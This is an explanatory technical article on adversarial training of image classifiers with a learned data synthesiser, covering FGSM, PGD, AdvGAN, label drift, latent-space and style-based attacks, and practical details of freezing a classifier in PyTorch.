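# Adversarial training with a learned data synthesiser: training a generator against a frozen classifier and retraining on what it produces

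## What the method is and what it builds on

Adversarial training with a learned data synthesiser is a method for making a machine-learning classifier more reliable. One neural network learns to produce inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then trains on those inputs. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, so that its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stop changing.
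3. Train a second network, the synthesiser, to produce inputs that the frozen classifier gets wrong.
4. Retrain the classifier on those inputs with their correct labels, usually mixed in with the original data.

Papers also call the synthesiser a generator, an attacker network or an adversarial network.

### Terms

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives each possible label a probability. A loss function measures how bad that answer is as a single number, with higher numbers for worse answers. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number it depends on increases slightly. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights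 and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases. A frozen classifier can likewise be used to train a synthesiser, because gradients can be computed through the classifier without changing its weights.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an image that a network misclassifies because of a hardly perceptible change found by optimisation. The broader term "hard example" covers any input with a known correct label that the current classifier gets wrong or barely gets right. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to any one pixel or feature.

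Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack of a stated size, and without those two details the number means very little. In a white-box attack the attacker has the classifier's weights. In a black-box attack the attacker does not, and often computes the attack on a different network in the hope that it carries over. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give figures for a single classifier that show how much depends on the attack. They trained it to resist changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. (FGSM and PGD are two gradient attacks, explained below.)

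| Attack on the same classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| White-box, FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box, PGD with 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, PGD with 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Black-box, 7-step PGD computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| Black-box, 7-step PGD computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Running only the last of these attacks would make the classifier look almost immune. A high score can also come from gradient masking, where the classifier's gradients fail to guide the attack to damaging inputs that still exist.

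### The min-max objective and the usual ways to solve it

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs chosen to raise its own loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L the loss. The inner maximisation finds the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation picks the weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves et al., 2026) still starts from this formula and calls adversarial training the most widely used strategy for robustness.

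Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

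A linear score shows why such a crude step works. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels (the number in an MNIST handwritten digit), where each weight has size 0.05. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in its worst direction shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift it by about 0.35. For a linear classifier, FGSM gives the exact worst case. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

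The same gap between worst-case and random changes appears in training. A deeper network in their experiments misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, because noise rarely produces difficult examples.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out:

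$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. (Some papers call this attack PGM.) Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best that any attack using only gradients can do. The experiments support this conjecture well but do not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

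When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on examples from FGSM, the weaker solver, with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness against PGD. Researchers still use one-step training because it is fast, and they are still trying to fix this kind of overfitting in work such as *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026).

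### Letting one network solve the inner problem

FGSM and PGD compute each input's perturbation from scratch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so seven-step PGD needs 350,000 gradient computations per pass over the data just to create the adversarial examples. Some methods still attack each input separately but compute fewer gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, uses a variant in which one backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation.

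A synthesiser replaces the separate searches with a single one. Its weights φ are the same for every input, and training adjusts them to raise the average loss:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\tanh(G_\phi(x)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

G is the synthesiser, and the tanh function limits its output to between −1 and 1 so that the change stays within budget. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) use this form in *GENADA* to attack time-series classifiers. Once trained, the synthesiser makes a new example in one forward pass, without the classifier's gradients. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, timed theirs at under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. Those times exclude training the synthesiser, which requires many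 gradient computations through the classifier, so the method saves computation overall only if the synthesiser is used on enough inputs.

A shared network may have an advantage besides speed. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* that it can learn structure common to many perturbations, which a per-input search has to find again each time.

The attack is limited by what the synthesiser network can express. Suppose a classifier labels numbers below zero "A" and numbers above zero "B". The data are −0.1 (an A) and +0.1 (a B), and the attack can shift each by at most 0.2. An attack that chooses a shift for each input can push both points across zero, so robust accuracy is 0%. If the synthesiser can only add the same shift to every input, adding 0.2 pushes the A across zero but leaves the B correctly classified. Measured robust accuracy is then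 50%, although the classifier is just as fragile. A synthesiser whose shift could depend on the input could push both points across zero.

The synthesiser's average loss can never exceed the true inner maximum, because each of its outputs is one of the allowed changes. Baronov and colleagues split the shortfall into how far the network's best possible setting is from the ideal attack and how far training stopped short of that setting. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, see the limit partly as an advantage, since an attacker with finite capacity, whose output does not directly depend on the classifier's weights, is closer to a real black-box attacker. That is a reasonable point about which threat to prepare for, but it gives no assurance against PGD.

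### How this differs from a generative adversarial network

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), and the vocabulary overlaps enough to confuse. In the original GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed, a generator turns random noise z into samples, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The two networks play

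$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

with updates that alternate between them. In the ideal case the game ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ everywhere.

A GAN's generator learns to produce output that passes for real, while the synthesiser learns to produce output that a classifier mislabels. The classifier sorts inputs into classes and does not judge whether they are real or fake. Most synthesisers also start from a real training input and alter it, whereas a GAN's generator starts from noise. People who train a GAN mostly want the generator, but here the goal is usually the retrained classifier. Xiao and colleagues combine the two ideas by adding a discriminator to their synthesiser's training, so that its misclassified images also look natural. In the glossary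 of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn that "adversarial training" as a defence is not the same as the "adversarial training" of GANs.

### Offline and online schedules

The four-step loop at the start of this section is the offline schedule. Practitioners train the synthesiser against a frozen classifier until the synthesiser is good enough, store its examples, and then retrain the classifier. They may repeat the cycle in rounds, freezing the improved classifier and training a synthesiser against it. In the online schedule, the two networks train in alternation, switching every batch or every few batches, so the examples target the current classifier.

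With the offline schedule, stored examples may become less effective as the classifier changes. An early result offers slight evidence against this. In the FGSM work, Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made against the original network still caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples made against the adversarially trained network itself. This evidence is limited because it comes from a one-step attack on handwritten digits.

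### Two aims

People use this method for two purposes. The first is to defend the classifier against inputs deliberately chosen to make it fail. The second is to improve accuracy on natural inputs that are rare in the training data, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at dusk. Robust accuracy measures success at the first, but the right measure for the second is accuracy on real, unaltered examples of the rare kind.

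Evidence that adversarial training improves robustness is not evidence that it improves accuracy on clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that ordinary data augmentation uses changes likely to appear in the test set, such as shifted images, whereas FGSM examples are unlikely to occur naturally. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training improved both robustness and clean accuracy, reducing clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder data, robustness came with lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

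Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8, the robust models averaged 7.59 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust of them had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Across all four benchmarks, only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

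Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the second aim. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are of the rare kind. Retraining raises accuracy on the rare images from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 correct images, but lowers accuracy on the other 9,900 by one point, a loss of 99. Overall accuracy falls by 0.69 points even though the retraining achieved its aim. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed pedestrian would cause.

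### Origins

Training a network on examples that fool it is as old as the term "adversarial example". Szegedy and colleagues likened it to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of retraining on the examples a model gets wrong. They kept a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples in the training data and got MNIST test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without them. Their attack was a slow optimisation. FGSM made the approach practical a year later, and Mądry and colleagues based it on PGD in 2017. Learned attackers appeared over the same period. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, trained a "fooling generator network" against a fixed classifier, but it produced meaningless images that the classifier labelled confidently, rather than altering real ones. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017)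 trained networks to alter real images against a frozen classifier, and Xiao and colleagues followed with AdvGAN in 2018. Both papers were chiefly about attack and proposed retraining as a use for the results. Lee and colleagues had already used a generator for defence in 2017 with their Generative Adversarial Trainer. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), it added the generator's output to the training set after each generator update. Jiang and colleagues, and Wang and Yu, then trained attacker and classifier together.

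## Deciding what the synthesiser may change, and keeping the labels correct

A synthesiser trained only to raise the classifier's loss can do so by changing what the image shows. Suppose it alters a handwritten 3. One alteration leaves the digit scruffy but readable, and the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.9. Another closes the loops to make a clean 8. The classifier now correctly gives "3" a probability of only 0.01, so the loss against the old label is 4.6. Gradient ascent therefore favours the 8. If that image enters the training set still labelled as a 3, retraining teaches the classifier a mistake, a problem called label drift. Mislabelled images are hard to remove afterwards because they tend to have the highest losses, which makes them look like the synthesiser's most useful examples. The limits on what the synthesiser may change therefore have to be set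 before it is trained.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, state the condition that rules drift out. An altered image x̃, made from an image with label y, counts as an adversarial example only if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

Here f is the classifier and p is the true distribution of labels. The classifier must be wrong, and y must still be the most probable label under p. Nobody can compute p, so every practical scheme uses a substitute. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses the label that most human annotators would give. It also requires that people rate the altered image as hardly more modified than a real one. This second condition is necessary for an attacker who wants to escape notice. Training examples can omit it because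 an image of a 3 keeps its label even when the editing is obvious.

### A bounded change to each pixel

The simplest way to keep the labels correct is to set a perturbation budget, which limits how much the synthesiser may change each input. This assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class. The assumption is reasonable for small budgets, since shifting pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255 is very unlikely to turn a photo of a cat into one of a dog. On MNIST, however, researchers commonly allow each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assumption fails for some digits.

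Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small edits that change a digit's true class. For each of 100 test digits, they found a close match from another class and used it to build the edit. An edit succeeded if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. Automated edits succeeded on 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while edits made by hand at 0.4 succeeded on 88%. They then tried the edited digits on a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test digits, to give the same answer after any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automated edits and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but it made the classifier keep the original label on digits whose class had changed.

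These edits were deliberate attempts to change the label people would give, so an ordinary synthesiser with the same budget would probably change it less often. A better distance measure will not remove the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

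### Geometric changes and pasted objects

Another option is to let the synthesiser set only a few parameters whose effects people understand. Stutz and colleagues use six: two for translation, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The attack picks the worst setting t within a limit η:

$$\max_{\|t\|_\infty \le \eta,\; t\in\mathbb{R}^6} L\big(f(T(x;t)),\, y\big)$$

T applies the transformation to the image. The label stays correct if the limits exclude every setting that changes the class, and someone has to work out those limits for each task. A slightly tilted H is fine, but an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. On handwritten characters and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, training on the worst-case transformations improved test accuracy more than training on random ones. This kind of training prepares a classifier for shifted and tilted objects,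 but there is no reason to expect it to help against pixel noise.

With pasted objects the label comes from the construction, because whoever places an object in a scene knows what it is and where it is. Hou, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Histopathology Image Synthesis*, used this to train networks that outline cell nuclei in microscope images of tumours. Outlining one nucleus by hand takes about two minutes, and they put the cost of a fairly small training set at 225 hours of a pathologist's time. Their program erases the nuclei from a real image, draws random polygons and fills them with nucleus-like texture. The polygons then serve as the correct answer. A network called the refiner, which is the synthesiser in this design, retouches the result by minimising

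$$L_G = 1.0\,L_{\text{reg}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{real}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{hard}}$$

The first term penalises departures from the unretouched image. The second comes from a discriminator and rewards realism. The third is the negative of the outlining network's loss, so lowering it makes the image harder for that network to outline.

The refiner could make an image very hard by painting out a nucleus or moving its edge, but the polygon labels would then be wrong. Hou and colleagues chose the tiny weight of 0.0001 to make this unlikely. The hard examples still helped, as the average DICE score on real test images fell from 0.7738 to 0.7491 without them. DICE measures the overlap between predicted and true nuclei, and a score of 1 is perfect.

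The weight of 0.0001 will not transfer to other tasks, because it depends on the scale of the other losses. A weight also only penalises drift, whereas a hard limit on a parameter prevents it beyond a certain point. The evidence that the labels stayed correct is indirect. A pathologist judged 64 of 100 refined patches to be real, compared with 87 of 100 genuine ones, but that test measured realism, not whether the nuclei still matched their polygons.

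### New images from a class-conditional generator

A class-conditional generator takes a label and a list of random numbers, called the latent code, and produces an image of that class. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Nearby codes usually give similar images, so an attack can alter an image by adjusting its code instead of its pixels.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used such a generator to make adversarial images that are not copies of any real one. Their generator, an AC-GAN, comes with an auxiliary classifier c that learns to recognise the classes during training. To make an image of class y that the target classifier f labels as t, they search for a code z that minimises

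$$-\log f(t\mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$$

The first term rewards the wrong answer t. The second penalises codes that stray from a random starting code z⁰ of length m, which also keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. The third penalises images that the auxiliary classifier does not assign to y. Whether the label is correct therefore depends on the generator's conditioning, the code's closeness to a typical one and the auxiliary classifier's prediction.

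None of these guarantees a correct label. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit to fool a classifier with a certified defence, and five people labelled each image, with an "N/A" button for anything unrecognisable. The majority put 86.6% of the images in the intended class, including 96.8% of the 8s but only 48.3% of the 1s. Training on all 10,000 images without checking them would add about 1,340 with a wrong or meaningless label, including over 500 intended as 1s.

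The generated images expose failures that attacks limited by a pixel budget miss. Against the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the best published pixel attack succeeded 10.4% of the time. The generated images succeeded 85.2% of the time, counting only those that people still placed in the intended class.

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) retrained classifiers on images made by this method. Accuracy on such images rose from 13–16% to about 85%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 1.1 on CelebA (faces classified by gender). They attribute this drop to poor image quality, which they trace to the requirement that two classifiers disagree. That is plausible, but wrong labels at the rate Song and colleagues measured could do similar damage,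 and the comparison does not separate the two.

### Small moves in latent space

A more cautious design starts from the code of a particular image and changes it only slightly. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, together with an encoder that finds the latent code of a real image. They moved each number in the code by at most 0.3, kept it between −2 and 2, and decoded the result. This protects the label because a generator trained only on 5s, for example, will mostly draw 5s.

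The resulting images stay close to the data distribution, meaning the images that could plausibly turn up in the data, which papers often call the manifold. The changes are meaningful, such as a missing tail on a handwritten 8. Ordinary pixel attacks move images away from the distribution, almost at right angles to it. Stutz and colleagues argue that an adversarial example on the distribution is a test error found by deliberate search, so training on such examples should improve accuracy on new data. This training did improve accuracy, most clearly when real training images were scarce, though the benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were poorer. It did not improve resistance to ordinary pixel attacks.

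They also replaced the separate generators with one shared by all classes, and cut the permitted move from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate, which amounts to a controlled test of label drift. Some images still crossed into another class, and the classifier trained on them did slightly worse on test data than one trained normally.

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on more varied images. They took photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and replaced each with the closest match the image generator StyleGAN could produce, so that every image had an exact latent code. The pixel budget was 4/255 and the latent budget was 0.02.

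| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Under pixel PGD, 50 steps | Under latent PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel changes | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent changes | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Latent training raised clean accuracy by more than three points but left the classifier defenceless against pixel attacks. Training on both latent and pixel changes kept most of each benefit, but every update needs two attacks. Latent changes look like the better choice for improving accuracy on rare natural inputs, but a defence against deliberate pixel attacks has to include pixel changes.

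### Changing style and noise

Poursaeed and colleagues also use StyleGAN, but they alter its style and noise variables rather than the latent code. The style variables control broad features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and the noise variables control fine detail. Starting from a generated image, they adjust one or both sets of variables in small gradient steps towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and stop once it misclassifies the image. They discard any image that needs more than about ten steps, to keep out unrealistic ones. They then train on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

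Clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, and from 95.7% to 96.2% on high-resolution faces. An object detector's average precision rose from 39.0% to 40.2%. These gains are small, and the results table shows no spread over repeated runs. The same paper compares training methods on LSUN against several attacks:

| Training examples | Clean | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
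|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and noise changes | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Most of the narrow methods protect well against their own attack but poorly against the others. Training on style and noise changes gives moderate protection against all the attacks. AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, also preserves clean accuracy, scoring 89.4%.

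The 39.4% under PGD is hard to reconcile with the 0.25% that Lin and colleagues found after latent training. Noise variables affect fine detail, which may explain part of the gap. A difference in attack strength may explain more, but the table gives neither the attack's perturbation budget nor its number of steps.

Poursaeed and colleagues (2021) had people label 4,800 of the adversarial LSUN images, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class (99.7% for noise changes, 98.7% for style). The labels on the face images are less certain. Gowal and colleagues had earlier restricted a similar method to fine changes because they thought coarse ones might depend on the label. Poursaeed and colleagues disagree, saying that coarse style changes do not alter gender. But an earlier version of their paper, *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and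 colleagues, 2019), describes women's faces becoming more masculine and men losing their beards, which in a gender classification task moves the images towards the other label.

### Practical checks

The easiest safeguard is to clamp the synthesiser's parameters to a safe range, as the TERSE method does with the transformations it applies to pasted objects. Before training, developers should generate images at the extremes of the range and check whether the labels still hold. They should include combinations of extremes, because a rotation and a shear that are each harmless may make the label wrong when combined.

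An independent classifier can then filter the synthesiser's output. It should not be one used to train the synthesiser, because the images will already pass that classifier. Song and colleagues included an auxiliary classifier in the loss they used to generate images, and people still rejected 13% of the results.

Filtering also discards some good examples. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on images whose labels people had confirmed. An ordinarily trained network got 92.7% right and a certified one 77.1%. Used as filters, these networks would have discarded about 7% and 23% of the correctly labelled images. The discarded images are probably the most useful ones, since they fool more than one classifier. An image that passes the filter can also still look unrealistic, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out about the auxiliary classifier.

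The remaining option is human review of a sample, which Dunn and colleagues also used for their generated images. The sample should cover each class separately, because an overall error rate of 13% can include a rate of 52% for the digit 1. If 60 random images from a class all have the right label, an error rate above 5% is unlikely, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. Ten classes would therefore need 600 images. Reviewers need a "none of these" option, and including some unaltered images will show how reliable the reviewers are. On plain MNIST digits, the majority votes that Song and colleagues collected were right 99.6% of the time.

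Fazlija and colleagues add tests for colour blindness, comprehension and attention. In their study of 346 participants, none of six recent attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion models, produced images that passed as unmodified. Images that fail only on realism may still be usable for training, though they could lower clean accuracy. Images with the wrong label should be discarded. Relabelling the false 3 as an 8 would correct the label, but the classifier already classifies it as an 8.

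## Training the synthesiser against the frozen classifier

Once the developer has fixed what the synthesiser may change, training it is an ordinary optimisation problem. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run the images through the synthesiser and add its output to them.
3. Run the altered images through the frozen classifier and compute the loss.
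4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the synthesiser's weights, and update only those weights.

The gradient in the last step is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \phi}$$

Here φ stands for the synthesiser's weights and x′ for the altered image. The first factor comes from the classifier and is the pixel gradient that FGSM and PGD also use. The second factor comes from the synthesiser and describes how each pixel changes with the synthesiser's weights.

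### What freezing means in practice

The classifier's weights must stay fixed while gradients pass through it to the synthesiser, as in Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks. In PyTorch, a deep-learning library, every array of numbers has a `requires_grad` flag, and developers freeze the classifier by switching the flag off for its weights. Gradients still reach the synthesiser because the altered image it produces requires a gradient and, according to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the output of an operation requires a gradient if any of its inputs does.

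Two mistakes are easy to make when freezing the classifier. Running it in PyTorch's "no-grad" mode stops gradients from the loss reaching the synthesiser, so the synthesiser learns nothing. Leaving the classifier's weights in the optimiser makes the loss rise quickly, but mostly because training is making the classifier worse.

Batch normalisation layers can change the classifier even when all its weights are frozen. These layers rescale the values inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, they use the statistics of the current batch and also update running averages for later use. The running averages are not weights, so setting `requires_grad=False` does not stop them updating, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation* confirms. Suppose a layer's running mean is 0 and the altered images have a mean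 of 1 at that layer. With PyTorch's default setting, each batch moves the running mean a tenth of the way towards the batch mean, so it reaches about 0.65 after ten batches.

Evaluation mode prevents this by using the stored averages without updating them. It also turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. PyTorch controls evaluation mode and gradient settings separately, so freezing a classifier properly requires setting both. A quick test is to compare the classifier's outputs on the same clean images before and after training the synthesiser, which should be identical.

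### Rewarding mistakes

AdvGAN, the method of Xiao and colleagues, trains its synthesiser to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The first term rewards misclassification, the second realism and the third small changes. The weights α and β set their relative importance.

Maximising the cross-entropy on the correct label rewards the synthesiser for causing misclassification, but the synthesiser then learns mostly from images that the classifier already gets wrong, which need no further change. Let q be the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score (the number that the final layer converts into a probability) has size 1 − q. This is 0.99 for an image that the classifier gets wrong with q = 0.01, but only 0.01 for an image that it gets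 right with q = 0.99.

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a margin loss that Carlini and Wagner had developed for attacks. Their version aims at a chosen wrong class. The equivalent for any mistake is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(f_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} f_i(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

where f_y is the score of the correct class. The loss is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and it is zero once the classifier is wrong.

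*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha et al., 2017) instead minimises −log(1 − q), taking the classifier's prediction on the clean image as the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to that label's score has size q, so it is large when the classifier is confident in the label and shrinks as that confidence falls.

| Loss | Gradient on the correct class's score at q = 0.99 | At q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
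| Cross-entropy, maximised | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| −log(1 − q), minimised | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Margin, minimised | 1 | 0 |

Either of the last two is a better default for making training examples. They also make label drift less likely, because the synthesiser gains little or nothing by changing an image further once the classifier misclassifies it.

### Rewarding realism and small changes

AdvGAN's second term needs a discriminator, which trains alongside the synthesiser. Only the classifier stays frozen. Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of the GAN loss because it trains more stably. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, write out the two sides:

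$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D(x+G(x))-1)^2\big]$$

$$L_D = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D(x)-1)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+G(x))^2\big]$$

The discriminator D learns to output 1 for real images and 0 for altered ones, while the synthesiser learns to produce altered images that D scores as 1. An altered image that scores 0.2 gives the synthesiser a loss of 0.32, and one that scores 0.9 gives a loss of 0.005.

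The third term penalises large changes:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big]$$

The double bars denote the change's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The term is zero for changes shorter than c. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so moving each of them by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. If 8/255 is the most each value can move, setting c above 1.74 would make the term useless.

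Xiao and colleagues tested the loss terms on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The misclassification loss with a plain penalty on length fooled the classifier 86.2% of the time. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and the full loss, which includes the discriminator term, reached 98.3%. The last increase is surprising because requiring realism should restrict the attack. The discriminator may have stabilised training, but Xiao and colleagues do not explain the gain or report repeated runs.

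They also showed people pairs of larger photographs, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But each pixel could change by at most 0.01, and changes that small are hard to see with or without a discriminator, so the study gives little evidence of how much the discriminator contributed.

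Choosing α and β takes some trial and error. Xie and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1 for each and picked 0.01 for both, the pair with the best average of attack success and similarity to the original image. Training examples don't need to resemble the original as closely as attacks do, so a different balance may suit them.

### Keeping every change within the budget

The hinge term only discourages large changes, so a hard limit has to come from the synthesiser's output layer. Baronov and colleagues, Mopuri and colleagues, and Wang and Yu all use the output ε tanh(G(x)), which cannot change any pixel by more than ε. With ε set to 8 brightness levels, raw outputs of 0.5, −0.2 and 5 become changes of about 3.7, −1.6 and 8.0 levels. The altered image may still need clipping to the valid brightness range. If the original image was in that range, clipping never makes a change larger.

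Xie and colleagues clip the raw output to the budget instead. This also enforces the limit exactly, but the misclassification loss has zero gradient for any pixel whose raw output is outside the limit, so it cannot bring that pixel back within it. Tanh has a milder form of the same problem, since its slope falls to about 0.01 at a raw output of 3.

One of Baluja and Fischer's designs applies the tanh to the whole sum, computing tanh(x + G(x)). Applying it there keeps the finished image in the valid brightness range but places no useful limit on how far a pixel can move.

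### A worked example

A frozen classifier might have two input features with weights (2, −1) and predict "positive" when the weighted sum is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2), whose true class is positive, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier is correct.

Let ε be 0.3. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so lowering the first input and raising the second both lower the score. The best change is therefore (−0.3, +0.3), which gives the input (0.2, 0.5) and a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier now outputs "negative".

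A synthesiser has to find this change by gradient descent. Suppose that for this input it outputs two raw numbers, u₁ and u₂, both starting at zero, and that training can adjust them directly. The score is

$$s = 0.8 + 0.3\,(2\tanh u_1 - \tanh u_2)$$

At the start, the gradient of the score is 0.6 for u₁ and −0.3 for u₂. One descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves u₁ to −0.6 and u₂ to 0.3, which changes the input by about (−0.16, +0.09) and lowers the score to 0.39. The next five steps lower the score to 0.18, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.01, so the classifier misclassifies the input after the sixth step. The classifier's weights (2, −1) appear in every gradient but never change.

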